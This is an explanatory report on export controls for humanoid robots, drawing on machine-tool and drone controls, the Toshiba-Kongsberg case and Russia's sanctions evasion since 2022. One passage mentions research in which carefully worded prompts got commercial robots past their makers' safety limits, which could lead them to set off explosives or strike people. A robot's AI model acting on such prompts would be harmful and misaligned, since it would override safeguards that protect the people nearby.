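# Whether export controls can govern general-purpose humanoid robots

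## What is an export control, and what is a humanoid robot?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before certain goods, software or know-how leave a country. Governments use these controls mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from states and groups they consider dangerous. Many controlled items also have civilian uses. The *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, defines a dual-use item as a good, technology or service that has civilian uses and also has military uses or adds to military potential. Its controls apply to donations, exhibitions and technical assistance as well as sales.

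A general-purpose humanoid robot has a roughly human body shape and is sold to do many tasks. Chinese and US firms now sell them to ordinary customers. On 30 November 2026 China announced that from 29 December exporters will need licences for some legged robots and for related parts, software and know-how. A commerce ministry spokesperson said these items can be used in reconnaissance and bomb disposal and have "clear dual-use attributes" (Xinhua, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*, 2026).

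### From the order to the port

Suppose a US manufacturer receives an order for twenty humanoids from a warehouse company abroad. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), apply to the sale. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, five facts determine the seller's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as supporting a weapons programme.

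The seller first classifies the robot by searching the control list, the government's published list of items that need an export licence, for an entry that describes it. Each entry has a control number, such as 2B007. The seller can classify the robot alone or ask BIS for a ruling, but a seller who makes a mistake still needs any licence the rules require. An item that matches no entry goes into a residual class called EAR99. Chinese exporters also classify their own goods, using performance figures and main uses, and can send doubtful cases to the Ministry of Commerce.

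The seller then checks the destination. Each entry on the US control list gives a reason for control, such as national security or missile technology, and the seller looks up that reason against the buyer's country in a table called the Country Chart. A mark in the cell means the export needs a licence, unless one of several standing exceptions applies. A listed item may therefore need a licence for one country but not for another.

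China has no such table. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *China Releases Consolidated Dual-use Items Control List* (2024) described Chinese controls as not country-specific, but that is no longer true for drones. On 5 August 2026 the ministry ordered strict case-by-case review of listed drones, key parts and technology going to the United States, according to a Shenzhen city agency's weekly bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

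The seller then looks at the buyer and the intended use. BIS asks exporters to watch for "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business, a customer who declines installation already included in the price, or 120-volt equipment going to a country that runs on 220. If there is no red flag, the seller may rely on the buyer's account and has no general duty to verify it. But sellers may not keep themselves ignorant, for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use. If a warehouse company ordered twenty humanoids, the order would probably raise no red flag, whatever the company meant to do with them.

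If an export needs a licence under the Chinese regulation, the seller applies with the contract, a technical description or test report, and documents certifying the end user and end use. The ministry has 45 working days to decide, excluding time spent on expert opinions and site visits, but the limit does not apply when the cabinet or the Central Military Commission must approve the export. A single-item licence covers one shipment to one end user and lasts at most a year. A general licence covers repeated shipments for up to three years, but the exporter must show a working compliance system, a record of exporting the item, and relatively fixed sales channels and end users. A firm that sells robots to whoever orders one would find it harder to meet the last condition than a machine-parts supplier with six regular customers.

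The last step is the customs declaration. The US exporter files an electronic record with the licence number, or a code meaning that the shipment needs no licence, and keeps its papers for five years. In China, customs officers hold controlled goods that arrive without a licence. They can also challenge a shipment they suspect is controlled and hold it until the ministry or the exporter resolves the doubt. The November robot notice also requires an exporter whose product comes close to the controlled values to declare it as "not controlled" and enter the actual figures (text in 吴, 2026, *商务部、海关总署：对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制*). In April 2026, China's customs administration announced two new fields for restricted goods on the export declaration, one of them an identification code (深圳市商务发展促进中心, April 2026).

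Obligations under China's export controls continue after the goods are shipped. The exporter must report the arrival, installation and use of the goods. The end user promises not to change that use or pass the goods to anyone else without the ministry's permission. An end user who refuses to cooperate with a check can be put on a watchlist.

This procedure uses two kinds of control. Under list-based control, a robot that meets a listed description requires a licence, even if the buyer is blameless. End-use control depends on the buyer or the purpose, and it can apply to an item that is on no list. The US rules on prohibited users and uses apply, with some exceptions, to EAR99 goods as well as to listed ones. China's regulation likewise requires a licence in certain circumstances that the Export Control Law sets out, separately from its requirement for listed items.

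A seller can check whether a robot meets a list entry by measuring properties such as its weight or speed. End-use controls apply more widely, but they depend on what the seller knows or ought to suspect, and a buyer who wants a robot for an army has good reason to hide it.

### Who writes the lists

Most Western control lists begin as agreements among governments. The broadest of these agreements is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members set common lists of arms and dual-use items and apply them through national law. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participating states, including the United States, Japan, Germany and Russia. China is not a member. In 2025 the members revised entries on lasers and imaging sensors, among others, and dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights that they no longer thought militarily significant.

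Wassenaar members take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a change (NTI, *Wassenaar Arrangement*). In 2025 Russia vetoed several additions, but a growing number of states and the EU adopted controls on the disputed items anyway, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. As a result, the EU's September 2026 list update combines what the groups agreed in 2025 with extra commitments that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). A new entry for humanoid robots would also need consensus, or individual states or the EU would have to adopt it without one.

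The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is older and narrower. Seven industrial countries formed it in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and it now has 35 members, again without China. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding. It has no binding obligations or means of verification, and each government applies the guidelines at its own discretion. But members agree to consult one another before selling a listed item that another member has refused to sell. Since 2003 they have also had to maintain end-use controls for unlisted items that may be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

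The United States divides its export controls between two lists. *The Commerce Control List*, published in the eCFR, covers dual-use goods, software and technology and some less sensitive arms. The State Department's Munitions List covers items that the government treats as military. For example, semi-automatic rifles come under the Commerce list and fully automatic ones under the Munitions List. The choice of list matters to a robot maker because each has its own agency and rules.

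China's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2020) similarly covers dual-use items and military products in separate sections. In November 2024 the government merged its dual-use lists into one, which has about 700 items according to the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *China's dual-use export control regulations*. The merged list uses five-character control numbers that resemble the American ones. In 2B905, the number for legged robots, the 2 stands for materials processing and the B for testing and production equipment, according to Squire Patton Boggs' published key. The older system used customs commodity codes, which could not describe software or know-how.

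List entries are commonly narrowed in two ways. One is a threshold, a measurable value above which an item is on the list. Under the missile regime's best-known threshold, members apply a strong presumption of refusal to any rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The other is the phrase "specially designed", a legal test that limits an entry to items made for a particular controlled purpose or product. The US entry for rifle parts, for example, covers barrels and triggers specially designed for the listed rifles. Without some such limit, a control on robot joints could also cover motors for lifts and washing machines. However, the "specially designed" test depends heavily on the designer's intent, which inspectors cannot measure at a port.

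Even a well-drafted entry can fail if a buyer refused a licence can get a comparable item from another country, a condition called foreign availability. This concern openly influenced US drone policy in September 2025, when the State Department relaxed its reading of the missile regime and announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an unnamed official told Reuters the alternative was "ceding that space to Turkey and China". *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes both the complaint that foreign makers are undercutting US firms and the view of other observers that the regime's standards work and are worth keeping.

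### The parts of a humanoid

A humanoid moves using electric motors at its hips, knees, shoulders and elbows. Makers often package each motor with a gearbox, a position sensor and driver electronics in a single drive module called an integrated joint. The motor spins fast but with little turning force, and the gearbox trades speed for force. The position sensor measures the joint's angle, and the electronics adjust the current until the joint reaches the angle or force the computer has commanded. A leg needs several of these joints working together, because each step shifts the robot's weight and the other joints have to compensate.

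A humanoid robot's hands range from two-finger grippers to sets of jointed fingers, and they largely determine which objects it can use. The robot senses its surroundings with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Motion sensors help it balance, and touch sensors help it gauge its grip. A battery powers all of this and limits how long the robot can work between charges. A larger battery extends that time but adds weight for the legs to carry.

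Recent humanoids differ most from older robots in their control software, which runs on the onboard computer. A learned control model is a trained neural network that turns sensor data and instructions into movements. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe a leading type, the vision-language-action model. It controls a robot through the same kind of prediction a chatbot uses to produce the next fragment of text, but works over a sequence that mixes images and words. Given a camera view and the instruction to put a cup on a shelf, it produces the movements.

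A humanoid robot is general-purpose because new software, more training, or sometimes just a new instruction can change its task while the hardware stays the same. A conventional factory arm repeats a programmed weld, and someone has to reprogram it, and often refit it, before it can do anything else. Perlo and colleagues cite robots that had unpacked groceries with little prior context. They also cite research in which commercial robots had the same weakness as chatbots. Carefully worded prompts could bypass the maker's built-in safety limits, which could allow the robots to set off explosives or deliberately run into people.

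That causes trouble for a system in which officials judge items largely by fixed physical properties. The missile threshold works because range and payload closely match what governments fear, and a software download can't add 200 km of range. The two military uses that the Chinese ministry named, reconnaissance and bomb disposal, have no comparable physical property. A robot on reconnaissance walks, looks and transmits what it sees, and so does one patrolling a warehouse at night. Bomb disposal requires a steady approach and careful handling of an unfamiliar object, as does unpacking groceries. Customs officers see the robot as it is on the day it ships, but the software that gives it a new skill may arrive over the internet a year later. Software can need its own licence, but both the US and the Chinese rules generally exempt software that is already public.

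Hardware limits what a humanoid can do, because software cannot make a weak joint strong or a small battery last all day. Perlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that the models that control robots were only slowly being paired with hardware good enough to use them. Export controls also covered other general-purpose machines before humanoids. A computer-controlled machine tool will cut whatever shape its program describes, and governments have long controlled such tools by their accuracy. For a humanoid, the equivalent would be a physical property that soldiers need and most civilian customers do not. Weight, speed, range and tolerance of extreme cold are the obvious candidates, and China has chosen thresholds for all four.

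### Three tests

An export control on humanoids has to pass three tests, and it can pass one while failing the others.

Classifying means separating controlled items from uncontrolled ones. The exporter and the customs officer should classify the same robot the same way, and the classification should be related to the robot's military usefulness. A weight threshold of 80 kg is easy to apply, but it does little good if a 60 kg robot can do the same military job.

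Refusing an export licence is meant to deny the buyer something. The main threat to this is foreign availability. If a comparable robot is on sale in another country, the refusal loses the exporter a sale and delays the buyer by perhaps a few weeks. A refusal can still be useful if the substitute is worse, more expensive or slower to arrive, so how much it denies the buyer is a matter of degree.

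Tracking means knowing where the item goes after delivery. A licence specifies one end user and one use, but both can change soon after the item arrives. The warehouse company with twenty robots may sell five of them, lend two to a contractor, or go bankrupt and have them all sold by an auctioneer who doesn't know about the licence.

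## What did controls on machine tools achieve?

Submarine propellers, turbine blades and many missile parts have curved surfaces that a cutting tool must reach from several angles, and small errors in those surfaces can make the part noisy or weak. A basic milling machine moves its cutter along three straight axes. A five-axis machine also tilts or turns the cutter or the metal while it cuts, so it can finish a twisted blade without anyone stopping to reposition the metal. The same machine can make pump parts with a different program. If a government lets one go to a hostile country, that country's arms industry can use it for as long as it runs.

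### Axes and micrometres

The US control list covers machine tools in entry 2B001, which sorts them by how many axes they can move at once and how precisely each axis repeats a movement. Precision is measured by "unidirectional positioning repeatability", which is roughly how closely an axis returns to the same point from the same direction, so smaller numbers are better. For milling machines with five or more axes, the August 2026 text in the eCFR sets the limit at 0.9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) for an axis that travels less than a metre. The limit is 1.4 micrometres for travel of one to four metres and 6.0 for anything longer, presumably because precision is harder to maintain over a longer distance.

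A five-axis mill with 80 cm of travel on each straight axis is listed under 2B001 if at least one of those axes repeats to 0.9 micrometres or better. A mill whose best axis repeats to 0.9 micrometres is therefore listed, even if the other two repeat only to 1.3. If the best axis repeats to 1.0, the mill falls outside 2B001. A version of that second mill with 1.2 metres of travel on its best axis and the same precision would be listed, because the limit for the longer axis is 1.4. The shorter version may still need a licence, since the seller also has to check two other machine-tool entries, 2B201 and 2B991.

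Makers do not have to test every machine, and can instead measure five machines of a model under the international standard ISO 230-2 and use the average for each axis. The list's notes also cover models designed to fall just short of the limit. If an unlisted model comes within 0.7 micrometres of it, as the second mill does, the maker should have to reaffirm the figure every eighteen months. The entry exempts some machines that can make only one kind of product, such as crankshafts, engraved jewellery or false teeth.

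This is a good threshold because it is measurable and weapons makers need the precision. But it only works if somebody checks the toolmaker's test report against the machine.

### The Leningrad propeller mills

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee in Paris called Cocom. It had no treaty and no power to punish, so each member enforced the controls on its own firms. In the early 1980s its rules barred firms from selling machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet Union.

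The Soviet navy wanted such tools because a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy veteran, had revealed that the Americans were tracking its submarines by the noise of their propellers. Wrubel (1989) writes in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* that a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, early in 1980. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, agreed to supply the computers that would guide the cutters.

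The parties negotiated five contracts in 1981. Toshiba Machine sold four nine-axis propeller mills, with service and spare parts for five years. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts their price at $17.4 million. Each mill was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller nine metres across.

Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a different, two-axis model to an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for this simpler machine. No Japanese inspector questioned the application or noticed that the exported machine was not the one on the permit. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1987 that the mills went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, where Kongsberg employees restored the banned capability. Toshiba Machine then sold four five-axis mills for $10.7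 million and described them as drilling machines.

Wrubel notes that the sellers did not bother to route the machines through a third country. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union over eighteen months to install the first four, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. Western governments apparently noticed nothing until 1985 at the earliest. In the Japanese version of events, a Wako Koeki manager wrote to Cocom after trying and failing to blackmail those involved. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's personal account in one of the agency's journals, Japan rejected American complaints twice in 1986 before admitting the violation in 1987.

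The machine threatened the West only if it made Soviet submarines harder to find, and American officials claimed that its effect was large. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion over the next fifteen to twenty years to make up for it. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO used to be able to hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and could now hear them from only ten. King's College London records damage estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be very informative.

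There are good reasons to doubt the larger figures. The Soviet navy was already trying to make its submarines quieter. *The BELUGA Class Soviet SS and the Walker Spy Ring Impact* (Rule, 2013) cites an account in which the navy cancelled an experimental submarine because quietness now mattered more than speed. It also had other suppliers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, Norwegian police found that 140 Kongsberg control units had reached the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984, most through European firms that had attached them to other milling equipment. American officials first blamed the nine-axis mills for the quieter submarines, then blamed the five-axis mills, which were not all running until late 1984. According to *The Toshiba Case*, many in the Defense Department used and leaked the CIA's findings to argue for sharply higher spending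 on submarines.

The machines probably made naval propellers. Employees who visited the Leningrad plant said they saw one cutting a "very twisted propeller" of the kind a quiet submarine needs. But nobody has shown how much these eight machines helped quiet Soviet submarines.

The penalties were heavy by the standards of the time. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more, about 12% of its exports. Police arrested two employees, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager. In August 1988 the US Congress passed trade sanctions against the firms over the administration's opposition. In 1987 papers that the CIA has since released, the State Department argued that better controls in Japan and Norway would do more good than mandatory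 sanctions. Japan raised the maximum prison term for violators from three years to five and planned to increase its licensing inspectors from 34 to 80.

All this came after the machines were already in use. The threshold had been clear enough, since a nine-axis machine is hard to mistake for a two-axis one. Officials relied on a description of the machines and did not inspect them. Inspection might not have been enough either, because Kongsberg's staff restored the machines' full capability after delivery. A robot maker could do the same more easily by shipping a humanoid with its speed limited in software and removing the limit later with a download.

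### Russia's supply since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain and others tightened restrictions on precision machine tools. Japan, which went furthest, banned all exports of computer-controlled machines to Russia in April 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia circumvents Western sanctions for production of military technology*. Russia looked vulnerable because it had been importing 70–90% of its computer-controlled machinery.

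Imports rose anyway. Russia stopped publishing complete trade statistics in March 2022, so the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Machine Tools Serve as Russia's Safety Net* relies on United Nations trade data. They give these values for Russian imports, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Machining centres | Computer-controlled lathes | Laser, spark-erosion and similar machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
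| 2020 | 173.7 | 222.7 | 139.9 | 536.3 |
| 2021 | 212.8 | 209.8 | 165.2 | 587.8 |
| 2022 | 195.4 | 226.2 | 191.1 | 612.7 |
| January–November 2023 | 364.1 | 308.2 | 205.3 | 877.6 |

Russia therefore spent about 50% more in eleven months of 2023 than in all of 2021. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices, since dollar totals do not separate price from quantity. Machining centres, which can mill, drill and bore in one setup, account for more than half of the increase.

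Most of the new supply came from China. By the Jamestown Foundation's count, China's share of these imports grew from almost 13% in 2017 to 28% in 2021, then jumped to nearly 60%. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Machine Tool Industry* (2025) gives 20% before the invasion, 62% at the end of 2022 and 71% in 2024. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Acquires a Whopping $18.2 Billion in CNC Machines Despite Sanctions* reports an estimate of 62% between January 2023 and July 2024 from the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a research group, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector* quotes the same group as saying 80–90% for 2023 and 2024. The estimates probably count different goods, and customs codes are a poor guide to what was shipped, but China is far ahead of any other supplier in all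 of them.

The $18.2 billion in that headline includes components and consumables as well as more than 22,000 computer-controlled machines. China's 62% was worth $2.6 billion, which implies that the goods covered by those shares were worth about $4.2 billion in total. If those goods were all complete machines, their average price was around $190,000.

Western machines also kept reaching Russia through intermediaries. C4ADS's *War Machine* (2024) found that brokers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates buy used machines from resellers abroad and ship them to Russia. Some go to Russian arms contractors, and others to the Russian subsidiaries of foreign toolmakers that had supposedly left the country. A used machine is hard to control because its maker has already been paid and may not know that the owner is selling. Machines also reach Russia through Kazakhstan, which sends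 nearly all of its own machine-tool exports there, according to customs data analysed by S&P Global. Misclassified shipments through Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan probably hide more of this trade, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's arms industry still importing vital foreign CNC machines despite sanctions*.

Japanese-brand machines still reached Russia despite Japan's total ban. The Insider's *Tightening loopholes*, a study of Russian customs records, found that shipments of machines made by the Japanese firm Tsugami grew about 150-fold between 2021 and 2024. Tsugami was the leading Western-aligned brand reaching Russia through China in 2023 and 2024, and in 2024 it outsold the Chinese brands too. Russian factories evidently still preferred Japanese machines when they could get them, although The Insider adds that the quality of Chinese machines is gradually improving.

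Chinese machines often depend on foreign parts. Ukrainian military intelligence says many of those reaching Russia have controllers from Siemens and Heidenhain of Germany or Fanuc of Japan. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia increases imports of machine tools* explains that this is partly because Russian engineers know these systems and have written their part programs for them, and Russia is training more specialists to use them. The Insider's *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper *Die Zeit* into a German-Chinese toolmaker that kept supplying Russian arms firms after the invasion, often with Siemens controllers.

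The dependence has lasted. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can't Solve* reports that a Chinese firm under EU and British sanctions showed a machine with a Fanuc control panel at a Moscow trade fair in 2026. Nobody has established how the firm got the panel or how old it was. *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's missile makers use gear from seven countries* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a list of 30 foreign-made items at Russian arms plants, 17 of them from outside China. Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian agencies and media that want tighter sanctions, but the customs data support the same conclusion.

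### What the controls cost Russia

The controls did cut Russia off from its ordinary suppliers. By 2024, its direct imports of industrial goods from countries that strictly apply the sanctions had fallen below $200 million. Its total industrial imports were more than $9 billion in 2021, rose to more than $11 billion in 2023, and dropped to $7.7 billion in 2024. The Insider attributes the drop partly to closer oversight and partly to a shortage of money, and adds that some imports may have gone undeclared.

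The Insider found that shipments from China to Russia fell in every sector except metalworking. But Russian companies bought 693,000 machine tools of all kinds in 2024, nearly a third fewer than in 2023, according to consultancy figures in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Talks Self-Reliance, But 98% of Its Machine Tools Bought in 2024*. Both findings can be true because The Insider counted only shipments worth more than $20,000, and the consultancy must have counted many small tools.

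Russia has not managed to replace imported machine tools with its own. Domestic output doubled between 2020 and 2024, to 11,360 machines, but that was still only 1.7% of what Russian companies bought. Some Russian companies serving the arms industry, including the toolmaker StankoMashStroy, have instead been quietly moving production to China and handing over engineering knowledge that had never left Russia, according to a C4ADS report described in *Санкції в дії* (Roztropa, 2026).

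The controls could have done more to prevent the upkeep of Western machines already in Russia. Yurchenko (2026) reports in *Western machinery at the heart of Russian arms producers like Kalashnikov* that leaked documents show more than 50 Russian defence companies using precision machines from Germany, Switzerland and Sweden. A Russian firm, Galika-Service, kept them running with Western spare parts. Without those parts, some of the machines would presumably have stopped.

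The controls made Russia pay more middlemen, accept some machines it would not have chosen, and rely heavily on one country, but they did not stop it from expanding arms production. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, conclude that Russia's arms industry withstood sanctions better than most analysts had expected in 2022, and that China is a key reason. They want Europe to use its trade with China as leverage, which is a sensible option to consider when one large supplier is outside the controls. Nobody can say how many more missiles Russia would have built if it could have kept ordering machines from Germany and Japan.

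### Why machine tools were controllable at all

Governments had more trouble controlling know-how than machines. Entry 2E003 of the US list once required licences for two kinds of know-how. Paragraph .a covered how to develop interactive graphics, built into a machine's controller, for preparing or changing its programs. Paragraph .d covered how to develop controller software that turns design data into cutting instructions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) deleted both "because of the advancement of technology". The bureau added that such deletions do not change the number of licence applications, which suggests that hardly anyone had been applying. The same rule barely changed the limits on the machines themselves.

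Precise machine tools stayed controllable for longer because few firms could build them. The Soviet Union had to search the West for machines to mill its propellers, and Russian manufacturers still want controllers from a handful of German and Japanese companies. When most of the makers were in allied countries, their governments could agree on a common rule, even if they enforced it badly. Humanoid robots lack this advantage because China and the United States have no common list of controlled goods.

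Large, expensive machine tools were also easier to control. A 220-tonne mill worth more than $4 million takes months to build and install, and its maker knows where it is going. An official could reasonably spend a week on one application. The cheaper machines now reaching Russia are harder to track, as the trade in used ones shows, and humanoids are even easier to ship and resell. A robot the size of a person fits in a crate, and a dealer can keep a dozen in stock. Kyiv Post reports that at least 190 of the 210 Russian machine-tool importers in one Ukrainian study had worked with defence firms. Even for machine tools, then, an end-use control that named only the arms factories would miss many of the companies placing the orders.

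Humanoids resemble machine tools most in their need for service. Joints wear out, batteries age, and the maker may have to supply software updates. A maker can shorten a robot's useful life by refusing parts and updates, much as a toolmaker can by withholding spares. Some machine tools also carry devices that disable them if they are moved. But the lower price of humanoids weakens this form of control too. An army that wants twenty working robots can order thirty and use the extras for parts, while a factory cannot afford a second propeller mill for that purpose.

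## Why did drone controls fall behind the market?

Small drones are cheap, quick to assemble and easy to ship, whereas a propeller mill took months to install and only a few firms could build one. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have used small drones in enormous numbers, many of them commercial models or built from hobby parts. In 2026 the United States and China both loosened their controls on complete drones, explaining that machines they had once treated as sensitive were now ordinary products.

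### Range, payload and flying time

The missile regime (MTCR) sorts drones into two classes. Category I covers drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Their export faces the strong presumption of refusal, and members may never export the factories that make them. Category II includes other drones that can fly at least 300 km, whatever their payload, and members decide on those exports case by case. Shorter-range drones generally fall outside the regime, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The main exception is drones with large spraying tanks, which could spread chemical or biological agents.

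These numbers fit a vehicle for a nuclear weapon. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which the pilot steers by watching its camera feed, might carry a kilogram or two of explosive for 10 or 20 km. That payload is less than 1% of the Category I figure, yet such drones have become standard weapons in Ukraine.

The same thresholds did cover large surveillance drones that US officials wanted to sell. In New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, called the regime "gravely out of date" for many drones because they posed no nuclear threat. The United States had been proposing rule changes to the other members since 2017. In July 2020 it announced it would treat some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 km/h as Category II, which removed the presumption that their export would be refused. Vann Van Diepen, a former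 State Department official, warned that loosening the rules for drones could later help justify looser rules for conventionally armed missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service.

US entry 9A012 uses measurements that suit small drones better. Until 2026, it covered drones designed to fly beyond the operator's unaided sight if they had an endurance of an hour or more. It covered those with an endurance between 30 minutes and an hour only if they were also designed to take off and fly stably in gusts of 25 knots (46.3 km/h). Endurance means calculated flying time at sea level, in standard air with no wind. The gust condition presumably separated working drones from toys, since a drone that spots targets for artillery has to hold still in strong wind.

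Before the latest revision, most commercially available drones met these conditions, according to the law firm Steptoe. The typical FPV attack drone did not, because it usually flies for well under half an hour.

### A 45-minute drone in 2026

An electricity company could use a US-made camera drone that flies for 45 minutes and stays stable in 25-knot gusts to inspect power lines, and an artillery unit could use the same drone to look for targets. BIS changed the rules for this drone twice in 2026, on 20 January and 13 August. The table shows whether its maker needed a licence to sell it to a civilian buyer in each of five countries.

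| Buyer's country | Before 20 January | From 20 January | From 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | No | No | No |
| Germany | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At the start of the year, the maker could ship without a licence only to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) moved drones of this kind to a more lenient column of the Country Chart in January, without changing the thresholds. The maker could then ship to most Wassenaar members, including Germany, without a licence. Kenya is not a member, so a Kenyan buyer still had to wait for one.

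BIS estimated that the January rule would save 30 licence applications a year. The estimate also covers easier terms for some long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers. The number is small for such a large industry, probably because US firms have a small share of the market. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026) notes that relatively few of the world's top drone makers are American. The estimate also leaves out sales that US firms never pursued because of the licence requirement.

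In August BIS (2026) dropped the gust condition and raised the threshold for national-security controls to three hours. Most drones that fly for less than that now face only anti-terrorism controls. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, these still require a licence for Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Russia and the sanctioned regions of Ukraine. Sales to military users in several other countries, including China, also need a licence, so the "No" for China in the table applies only if the real buyer isn't a military user.

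The new three-hour endurance threshold is far above the old limit. A drone cruising at 100 km/h covers 300 km in that time, so the new threshold is close to the missile regime's range threshold. BIS has moved its separate rule for small drones most of the way back to the missile regime's rule.

Although the rule loosened the licence requirement for most sales, it also brought more drones under 9A012 by dropping the gust condition. A 45-minute drone that could handle only 20-knot gusts used to fall outside the entry. It now falls inside, as does a similar drone that flies for 20 minutes, provided it is designed to fly out of the operator's sight. Wilson Sonsini notes that sellers of such drones must now check more carefully for military buyers in China, Iraq, Venezuela and a few other countries.

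### The government's reasons

DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) summarises the case BIS made in August. Most commercial drones can already fly for longer than 30 minutes, and university courses, open-source communities and companies have spread the know-how for flights of an hour or more around the world. BIS concluded that the old controls were ineffective and disproportionately burdened US companies. In January it had argued that capabilities that once gave armies an advantage were now on sale to consumers for much less money.

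BIS was not a neutral judge of this, because it was carrying out a presidential order, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", that told it to speed up exports. The president also put tariffs on imported drones on the same day as the August rule. But the factual claim is easy to believe, since someone who wanted a drone that could fly for 45 minutes in 2025 and could not get an American one had plenty of Chinese options.

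### Controlling the camera

The August rule kept strict controls on drones that carry certain sensitive equipment, however long they can fly. Fox (2026), in *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*, lists thermal cameras, lasers, radar systems and precise navigation units. If the 45-minute drone carried one of the listed thermal cameras, its maker would again need a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, unless an exception applied.

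BIS worried that buyers would acquire "inexpensive, low-endurance drones that have high-performance, easily-removable payloads" just for the payloads. A foreign army, for example, could buy cheap drones and remove their cameras. This rule is sensible because the camera's military value does not depend on how long the drone can stay in the air. It would work equally well for a humanoid robot with a controlled thermal camera in its head, although the maker could avoid the control by fitting an ordinary camera and leaving the buyer to replace it.

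Drones designed for soldiers remain under stricter entries. If a maker adds even a minor feature for a military customer, and a civilian product would not include it, BIS expects the maker to review the drone against entry 9A610, which covers military aircraft. BIS also wrote that it would probably treat "certain UAVs that are capable of performing military reconnaissance" as specially designed for military use. This test is harder to apply, since any drone with a decent camera can do some reconnaissance.

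### China's lists since 2023

Chinese firms dominate the world market for commercial drones, so Chinese export rules affect more buyers than American ones. Guo Xiaobing (2026) gives a short history of the Chinese rules in *优化无人机出口管制及时且必要*. Guo directs arms-control research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, and supports the government's policy.

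In July 2023 China extended its export controls to high-power aircraft engines, long-range communication equipment, anti-drone systems and synthetic aperture radar, which makes images through cloud and darkness. It also imposed a two-year temporary control on drones over 7 kg that it thought buyers could easily convert to military use. A year later it ended the temporary control early and dropped its blanket restrictions on ordinary consumer drones, but began controlling precise motion sensors. The 2024 rules also banned exporters from selling any unlisted drone that they knew, or should have known, would be used for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

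China's August 2026 order on sales to the United States excluded listed drones and parts from simplified licensing (Zhang, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US*, 2026). A broader revision followed on 19 October and took effect on 18 November (China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号 公布优化调整无人机相关物项出口管制措施的决定*, 2026).

The revised Chinese entry has the same number as the American one, 9A012, and defines endurance in nearly the same way. It also includes the 25-knot gust condition that BIS had just dropped. The table compares the two countries' main thresholds for drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight, and omits licence exceptions.

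| Property of the drone | United States, from 13 August 2026 | China, from 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance under 30 minutes | Anti-terrorism controls only | No control based on endurance |
| Endurance of 30 minutes to 3 hours | Anti-terrorism controls only | Registration of each shipment, if the drone can handle 25-knot gusts |
| Endurance of 3 hours or more | Licence for all but three countries | Licence |
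| Range of 300 km or more | Missile-technology controls | Licence |
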